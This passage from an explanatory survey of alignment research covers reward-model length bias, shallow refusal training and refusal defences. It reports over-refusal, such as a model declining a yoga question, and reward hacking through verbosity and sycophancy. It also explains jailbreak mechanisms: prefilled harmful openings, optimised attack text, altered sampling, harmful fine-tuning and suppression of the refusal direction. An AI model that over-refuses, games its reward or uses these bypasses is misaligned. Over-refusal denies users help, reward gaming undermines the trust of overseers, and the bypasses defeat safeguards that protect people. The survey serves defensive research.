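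The two rates also need different graders. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a safety classifier such as Llama Guard correctly labels the refusal of a harmless question "safe", and so does not detect over-refusal. The paper therefore used Llama Guard to measure attack success and string matching to count refusals on XSTest. String matching is more defensible when the researcher wants to detect the refusal itself, but it still makes mistakes. When someone asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and Röttger and colleagues' program counted this as a refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two model judges, which largely agreed on over-refusal but differed substantially on which answers were harmful.

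Specialised work needs its own tests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on 141 prompts about biological research, some benign and some "dual-use" (seeking knowledge that could serve research or harm). It concluded that ranking models by refusal rate alone is misleading. One of its measures is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. The benchmark also records partial compliance, where a model answers but withholds some help. A simple count of refusals would treat such an answer as full compliance, even if the model withheld the only dangerous part or the only part a legitimate researcher needed.

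## Changing the reward and the loss to shorten answers (2024–2026)

A length-controlled win rate removes some of the credit a model gets for rambling, but making its answers shorter requires different training. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried changing the reinforcement learning, but answers were still longer than the supervised model's. From 2024, researchers concentrated on the reward model and on the methods that had begun to replace it.

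### Penalising length

The simplest remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. Suppose a reward model gives an answer an extra 0.1 for being 100 tokens longer than an equally good one. A penalty of 0.001 per token cancels this bonus. A penalty of 0.002 makes the longer answer score 0.1 lower, and with a KL weight of 0.04, the best possible policy writes the shorter answer about 12 times as often. Small errors in the penalty therefore matter as much as small errors in the reward.

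Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tested the length penalty on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Singhal and colleagues had set the penalty's weight from the spread of the reward scores. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the right weight also depends on how reward and length vary together, which changes as the policy changes. They used a fixed weight and tuned it by hand.

Their judge, GPT-4, favours long answers, so they trained many policies with different settings and compared the best scores at each average answer length. The penalty raised those scores, as did capping extreme rewards and limiting how far each update could move the policy. But the best settings depended on one another, and the team found no simple rule for choosing them. A stronger KL penalty also stopped answers from growing too long, but it lowered the scores by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

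### Separate scores for length and quality

Chen and colleagues' own method, ODIN, changes the reward model. An ordinary reward model ends in a single layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN has two such layers, called heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of their scores has to predict which answer people preferred. Extra terms in the loss push length into one head and out of the other:

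$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r^{Q}_w + r^{\mathrm{len}}_w - r^{Q}_l - r^{\mathrm{len}}_l\big) + \big|\rho(r^{Q},|y|)\big| - \rho(r^{\mathrm{len}},|y|) + \big|W_Q W_{\mathrm{len}}^{\top}\big|$$

The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the winning and losing answers, and $r^Q$ and $r^{\mathrm{len}}$ are the two heads' scores. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch of answers, computed separately for winners and losers. Minimising the loss drives the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. The last term pushes the two heads' weights, $W_Q$ and $W_{\mathrm{len}}$, to be perpendicular, so that the heads draw on different features. The team discards the length head before reinforcement learning.

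On a test set in which people had preferred the longer answer 66% of the time, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03. Its accuracy was 69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Policies trained with the quality head scored higher than the others at every average length from 210 tokens up. Eight college students also preferred their answers to those of policies of similar average length trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

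The quality head still favored longer answers more often than people did, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length. When people had preferred the shorter answer, its scores matched their choice only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. When they had preferred the longer one, its scores matched 82.4% of the time, down from 86.8%. These figures imply that it scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs. The ordinary reward model did so in about 78%, and people preferred the longer answer in 66%. This is probably because the correlation pools answers to different questions, while each pair contains two answers to the same question. A score can be uncorrelated with length across all questions and still rise with length within each one.

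### When the effect of length is not a straight line

The length penalty assumes that every extra token earns the same bonus, and ODIN measures length bias with a linear correlation. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes a method, FiMi-RM, that learns the shape of the effect. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. They then train a small network $f$ that receives only an answer's length and has to predict the reward model's score. Finally, they retrain the reward model with the loss

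$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \big|\rho\big(r(x,y),\,f(|y|)\big)\big|$$

This keeps the reward model accurate on human choices while making its scores unrelated to the fitted curve. Nothing is subtracted from the score afterwards. In this last stage, the researchers switch between the two networks every eight steps so the curve follows the remaining bias.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore penalize longer answers too much. A penalty that cancelled a bonus of 0.1 over the first 100 tokens would also take 0.1 from a 300-token answer relative to a 200-token one, although the reward model had given the longer answer no bonus for its extra length.

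The table compares four reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns give accuracy on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. For the other two columns, each reward model chose the best of eight answers from the same supervised model, and GPT-4 compared those choices with the supervised model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
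|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of these pairs. By the same calculation as before, the ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 65% of them and FiMi-RM in about 57%, close to the human rate. FiMi-RM lost almost no overall accuracy (69.8% against 70.1%). However, it fits one curve for all questions, using a network whose only input is the answer's length, so it can't adjust for questions that need a long explanation.

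### Reward models that now penalise padding

A correction can also go too far. In a maths test by Fein and colleagues, some recent reward models marked down correct answers for being padded. The table measures this effect as the share of cases in which a reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one of about 184 words. The last two columns give the results after Fein and colleagues applied their own correction.

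| Reward model | Concise | Padded | Concise, corrected | Padded, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The old model, DeBERTa, could not tell right answers from wrong ones when they were of similar length, but it usually chose the right answer when it was much longer. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. A fairly small language model wrote the padded versions, so mistakes it introduced may explain some of the drop. But a correction for length reversed most of the drop in three of the four newer models, so length was probably the main cause.

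On ordinary requests, the newer reward models still have a weaker form of the old preference for longer answers, some of which may be justified. Fein and colleagues found that all five models' scores rose with length on RewardBench 2, a mixed set of prompts. The correlation was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models. When the models scored 64 answers to the same open-ended prompt, only AllenAI's had a negative correlation with length, and it was slight (−0.06). The reversal in the table therefore applies to padding on maths problems, where extra words add nothing.

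The correction works on a reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers $h$ from which its last layer calculates the score. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for padded correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to a length of one. The result is a direction $p$ that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from every answer's activations before scoring:

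$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

This requires no retraining and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. For the 64 answers to each open-ended prompt, the team computed new directions from similar prompts, and the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In length-controlled comparisons, the answers chosen by four of the five corrected models beat the original models' choices more than half the time. The corrected AllenAI model's choices won only 46% of comparisons.

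Using the corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to maths problems raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Essentially all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. So the correction removes a measurable bias from good reward models, but there is little evidence yet that it helps them select better answers.

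Fein and colleagues also compared their method with one by Huang and co-authors that estimates a single length effect across all prompts. Huang's method cut the correlation over the pooled answers from 0.32 to 0.04. Within each prompt, however, the correlation's average strength was 0.12, slightly worse than with no correction. This supports the suspicion about ODIN's near-zero correlation. A reward model chooses between answers to the same prompt, so researchers should measure length bias within each prompt.

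Other biases persist in reward models. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues had suspected that InstructGPT's reward model had the opposite bias, a preference for hedging. The five models' scores also depended on the correct option's position in a list. Removing a direction from the models' internal representations nearly eliminated the penalty for uncertainty and reduced the effect of position in some models.

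The same approach failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. On questions they could otherwise answer, the reward models endorsed a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them reject users' correct suggestions, or caused other problems. The models favoured the writing styles of particular language models too. Fein and colleagues judged this preference too entangled with content to correct this way. Length is one of the easier biases to remove because a single direction captures most of it.

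### Preference training without a reward model

By 2024, many developers trained the policy directly on human comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that nine of the ten best models on a popular leaderboard of open models used DPO.

DPO comes from the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the supervised model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving that formula for the reward gives

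$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward is thus determined by how much likelier the tuned model is to write an answer than the supervised model was, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, that term cancels. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss removes the reward model altogether:

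$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside is an "implicit reward". Training raises the winning answer's probability relative to the losing answer's. It uses recorded pairs and needs no new answers from the policy.

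DPO can also produce verbose answers, even though the policy never searches for answers that a flawed reward model overrates. Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, and on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries, where the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and weaker KL penalties made them longer still. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat verbosity as a surface feature that RLHF and DPO both amplify.

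To find the cause, Park and colleagues calculated the implicit reward of different answers. On the training data, the reward had little or no relation to length. On answers that the DPO models wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. The team concluded that the implicit reward fails in the same way as an ordinary reward model does when it scores answers unlike those in its training data.

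Part of that relation is arithmetic, however, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term for each token. On text that the tuned model writes itself, each term of the implicit reward is zero or more on average, because the model tends to choose tokens whose probability training has raised. Longer answers would therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if training had taught the model nothing about length. The doubling in length is much stronger evidence of a problem than the correlation is.

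### A length penalty inside the loss

Park and colleagues' remedy brings the length penalty into DPO. If training maximises $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ instead of $r(x,y)$, the best possible policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving for the reward now leaves an extra term:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

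People's choices still depend on $r$, so this whole expression goes into the Bradley–Terry loss. As before, $Z(x)$ cancels. Writing $\Delta$ for the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\big]$$

The plus sign before the winner's length discourages long answers by weakening the update when the longer answer wins. Suppose the winner has 120 tokens and the loser has 80, with $\alpha = 0.01$. At the start of training, the policy equals the supervised model, so $\Delta = 0$. Ordinary DPO predicts a 50% chance that people prefer the winner, and the strength of its update is proportional to the remaining 0.5. The new loss adds $0.01 \times 40 = 0.4$, which raises the predicted chance to 60% and makes the update proportional to 0.4. If the 80-token answer had won, the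 predicted chance would have been 40% and the update proportional to 0.6. A win by the shorter answer therefore moves the policy about one and a half times as much as a win by the longer one.

The effect is clearer at the end of training. Suppose people choose the 120-token answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. Ordinary DPO predicts this rate when $\Delta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, training has by then multiplied the policy's odds of writing the longer answer rather than the shorter by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The new loss predicts the same rate when $\Delta = 0.6$, which multiplies the odds by only $e^{6}$, or about 400. The policy still favours the longer answer, which people preferred, but much less strongly.

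In Park and colleagues' experiments, the length term kept answers close to the supervised model's length. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the data. Adding the length term to DPO with the same KL weight made no statistically significant difference to the win rate, even though GPT-4 is known to favour long answers. The benefit was clearest when the models' answers were of equal length. A strong KL penalty also shortens DPO's answers, but models with a weak penalty and the length term had win rates almost 20 points higher on dialogue and about 15 points higher on summaries.

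The training runs also suggested that longer answers had obscured slower gains in quality. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate on dialogue within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the supervised model's. After that, only the length and the KL divergence grew. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, and the answers were about half as long. These results come from one small model and two datasets.

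A better reward model can also help shorten answers. *Bias Fitting* relabeled 8,000 pairs with an ordinary reward model and with FiMi-RM, then ran DPO on each set of labels. The Qwen model's answers averaged 254 tokens with the ordinary model's labels and 174 with FiMi-RM's. FiMi-RM's labels also raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%.

### Averaging over tokens

Another approach changes how the loss counts tokens. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, is a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the supervised model, divides each answer's log-probability by its length, and requires the winner to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

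$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in the earlier pair of answers, which have 120 and 80 tokens, DPO's sum rises by 1.2 for the longer answer and 0.8 for the shorter, before multiplying by $\beta$. The longer answer gains more only because it has more tokens. SimPO's average rises by 0.01 for both answers, so the longer one doesn't gain more.

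Averaging does not penalize length, though. An answer twice as long with the same average probability gets the same score, whereas Park and colleagues' loss penalizes every token. Dividing by length also spreads each update over more tokens in a long answer, so each token in a long losing answer is discouraged less than each token in a short one. The same division caused problems in training reasoning models.

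### Letting the user set the length

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, disputes the assumption behind all these methods that each question has a right answer length, which training should find. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the reader is on a phone or writing an essay. If the prompt doesn't specify a length, neither the labeller nor the model can know which is wanted. The researchers therefore trained models to obey a stated limit.

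They first tested existing models on 802 instructions from AlpacaEval, setting the word limit for each at the length of the shortest answer that three strong models had given without a limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time, GPT-4o 39.0% and Claude 3 Opus 37.0%, while the smaller Llama 3 8B exceeded it only 7.0% of the time.

The training method, length-instruction fine-tuning, makes new comparisons out of old ones. Suppose people preferred a 200-word answer to a 100-word one. The first new pair adds a limit of 210 words, which both answers meet, so the 200-word answer still wins. The second adds a limit chosen at random between 100 and 200 words. Now the 200-word answer breaks the limit and loses. If the shorter answer had won originally, it would win both new pairs. The researchers turned 3,200 comparisons into 5,954 new ones and ran DPO on the old and new pairs together.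 By their rule, 1,894 of the new pairs reverse the original choice. (The paper gives 1,083, which is the number of original pairs in which the shorter answer had won.)

The resulting models broke length limits less often and won more comparisons in which an answer over the limit automatically loses. Asked for help with handwriting, one of them wrote 12 words with a limit of 20, 31 with a limit of 40, 70 with a limit of 80, and 456 with no limit. The method therefore helps users who set a limit but does not necessarily shorten other answers. Control is still incomplete on newer models, and *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to recognise and control the length of their own output, describes precise limits as a persistent challenge.

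### Longer reasoning in reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On maths problems, a program can check the final answer, so training needs no reward model that could pass on a human preference for long answers. Yet the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero lengthened throughout its training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth came from a flaw in the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

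GRPO has the policy write a group of $G$ responses to the same question and compares them with one another. Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, it maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} w_{i,t}\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The advantage $A_i$ is positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones, and $w_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its old one. Dividing by the response's length, $|y_i|$, causes the problem.

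Suppose a group contains two correct and two wrong responses, with advantages of +1 and −1 respectively. If the wrong responses have 200 and 800 tokens, each token of the first gets a push of −0.005 and each token of the second only −0.00125. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong response by making it longer. Among correct responses, the update favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger positive push. Unlike length bias in a reward model, this bias comes from the update rule, since the program that checks the answers ignores their length.

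Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. In training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses grew longer under both versions while the rewards were rising. Once the improvement slowed, responses kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO, which also made wrong responses much shorter with no loss of accuracy. The team found the same division by length in five popular open-source programs for PPO, the older algorithm used for InstructGPT, although PPO's published formula does not contain it.

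Other studies support the explanation but differ on its importance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a related method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong responses than on right ones alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that GRPO left one small model's wrong responses much longer than its correct ones, though hard questions can also make a response both long and wrong. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects on right and wrong responses roughly cancel in GRPO, and that the problem is worse in a successor, GSPO. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO, and a similar correction that gives every token in the group equal weight, as only partial solutions.

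These results concern a different kind of length from the verbosity that OpenAI listed in 2022. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, markers separate the reasoning from the answer meant for the user, but the algorithm counts both as one response. On a maths problem, most of that length is reasoning, which many chat products hide or summarise. Long reasoning takes up the user's time and the provider's computing power, but it doesn't always lead to a long answer. A model can reason for thousands of tokens and answer in a sentence, or reason briefly and write a padded answer. Correcting GRPO does not stop a reward model from favouring long final answers, and readers can't tell from an average of the combined length which part a remedy has changed. Cutting the reasoning, unlike cutting the answer, could also make a model easier to jailbreak, because Zaremba and colleagues' human red-teamers found o1-preview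 harder to jailbreak when it reasoned for longer.

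## How shallow refusal training was, and attempts to deepen it (2024–2025)

Reward models use length as a shortcut because it is easier to detect than quality. Safety tuning allows a similar shortcut, because most refusals open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and a model that has written those words will usually go on to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety tuning had taught models little more than this opening. If so, anything that changes the first few words of an answer can prevent the refusal.

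### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues tested two open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The team then supplied the first words of a refusal to the base versions of both models, which had no safety tuning. Base Llama 2 answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully when it wrote its own opening, but only 2.1% to 16.4% when it continued from a refusal phrase. For base Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Even a model with no safety tuning has learned from ordinary text that a refusal tends to continue as one. Developers could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first words of its responses.

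To find out whether safety tuning had worked this way, the team measured its effect token by token. They took a harmful answer $h$ to each request $x$, fed it to both versions of the model, and compared their predictions for each next token:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\big)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$. A large $D_k$ means that tuning changed what the model would write at that point. In both models, $D_k$ was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

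Neither stage of training discourages a model from continuing a harmful answer once it has started one. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, the policy learns from its own answers. Once those answers nearly always open with a refusal, the reward model has almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

Qi and colleagues mention that other researchers had also seen the difference between base and tuned models fade over the course of ordinary answers, so the curve alone doesn't prove that safety tuning took a shortcut. The experiments in which the team supplied the opening of the answer are more direct evidence.

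### One weakness behind several failures

The chance of a harmful answer is roughly the chance that the model opens by complying, multiplied by the chance that it continues harmfully from there. Suppose these are 0.1% and 90%. The model then gives a harmful answer about once in 1,100 tries and looks very safe in ordinary tests. But if a user can force the opening, the chance of a harmful answer rises to about 90%.

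When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama 2 continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Anyone running an open model can write the start of its answer. Other attacks change the opening indirectly. Programs that search for attack text usually look for a string that makes a compliant opening likely, because that is easier than optimising for a whole harmful answer. Changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words can also produce an unusual opening by chance.

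The finding also suggests how competing objectives, one of the two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues proposed, lead to a harmful answer. An instruction about the form of an answer affects its opening, which is where safety tuning had most of its effect.

Further training can also remove a model's refusals. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most in the first few tokens. After six updates, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Customers can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the rate to 23.4% in Llama 2, though it made almost no difference to Gemma.

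### Two fixes

Qi and colleagues first tried to teach the model to recover from a bad start. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. In half of the training examples, the refusal followed the request as usual. In the other half, it came after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, with $k$ drawn at random from 1 to 100. The result reads strangely, because it breaks off its instructions in mid-sentence to refuse. The loss was

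$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\phi(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\phi(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$, to keep its behaviour on such requests the same. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
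| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised attack text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The fix only slightly lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It nearly eliminated failures when the team supplied the opening of the answer, the situation the new training data imitated, but about half of the previously successful attacks with optimised text still worked.

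The second fix protects the opening during fine-tuning. The team replaced the usual loss with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss resists change at token $t$. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. At the start, every token gets a normal update. Once fine-tuning has made a token $e$ times as likely as before (about 2.7 times), the update shrinks to 24% of normal strength if $\beta_t = 2$, but only to 95% if $\beta_t = 0.1$. The model can therefore learn new content while its openings stay almost fixed.

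With this loss, fine-tuning on the harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6% in Llama 2, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. After fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries, the rate was 3.2%, and the quality score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. The drop was larger in school maths, where Llama 2 answered 37.4% of the problems correctly after constrained fine-tuning and 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, although Gemma's score did not fall. The method suits a company that runs the fine-tuning for its customers. It can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever trains it chooses the loss.

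Researchers were still using the token-by-token approach in 2026. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO, totaled across the whole answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The models trained in stages were also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer.

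### A direction for refusal

A second line of research examined models' internal activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, one direction in the activations largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Fein and colleagues later found a similar direction for wordiness in reward models.

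Suppressing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on general knowledge and maths, though the models did somewhat worse on a test of common misconceptions. Refusal was therefore easy to separate from the abilities it was meant to restrain. This tampering requires access to a model's internal workings, so it mainly threatens open models. But Arditi and colleagues also found that a piece of optimised attack text in the prompt suppressed the same direction in one small model.

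They cautioned that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself, and that the result might not hold for larger proprietary models. Later work has confirmed that such directions exist but has revised the idea that there is only one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions, called concept cones, whose directions all influence refusal. The cones had up to five dimensions, though the directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew. The team also looked for directions that influence refusal independently. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers, so the team required that suppressing one leave the other's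 strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test and still influenced refusal, so a defence that protects only one would leave others open to attack.

Refusals also differ in kind. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of request, including dangerous ones, incomplete ones and ones beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, and those for safety refusals formed a group. Strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of dangerous requests, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear or that they could not fulfil. So the original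 finding holds fairly well for safety refusals but not for refusal in general.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 conference paper, found a direction for harmfulness distinct from the one for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction mostly produced refusals without changing that assessment. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, so the model answered requests it still represented as harmful. A detector built on the harmfulness signal matched or beat a version of Llama Guard.

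This signal also persists deep into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a model's answer and examined the activations there. These activations easily distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the difference grew as the answer went on. Activations at the answer's own tokens were much less informative. The shallowly tuned models therefore had information that they did not use. *HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together in both the prompt and the answer.

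### Circuit breakers

In 2024, other defences appeared that act on the internal activity that produces harmful answers. The best known is circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They reasoned that harmful requests can be worded in countless ways, but the answers have to pass through similar internal states. If training makes those states unusable, the wording of the request should matter much less.

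The method needs two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, often without the requests that prompted them, so that the model's existing refusals don't get in the way. The other contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that look harmful, and, for Llama 3, correct refusals. With $a_0$ for the original model's activations and $a$ for those of the model in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\max\big(0,\cos(a_0,a)\big) + c_r\,\lVert a_0-a\rVert$$

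The first term applies to harmful text and pushes the activations towards a right angle with the direction they had before training. The second applies to the other text and keeps its activations where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. When the finished model begins a harmful answer, its activations move away from their original direction, and the text becomes incoherent or turns into a refusal.

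Zou and colleagues tested the method with HarmBench on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For comparison, they also tested a Mistral model that the HarmBench team had trained against one type of optimised attack text. The table gives attack success rates.

| Test | Mistral | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
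| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Optimised attack text | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prompts refined by a language model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Opening supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Adversarial training worked best against the attack used in training and did little against prompts refined by a language model. Circuit breakers were much more consistent across attacks and only slightly reduced general ability. With them, Mistral's score on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, fell from 7.60 to 7.53. The adversarially trained model scored 6.00, but its developers had used only supervised fine-tuning, which may explain part of the gap.

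The drawback was clearer in over-refusal. On harmless requests from real conversations, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. The protection also depended on the training data. A model trained on one category of harm, such as cybercrime, resisted that category well but others less reliably. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to conversations with a single exchange, so their results don't cover requests that a user splits over several turns.

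### Latent adversarial training

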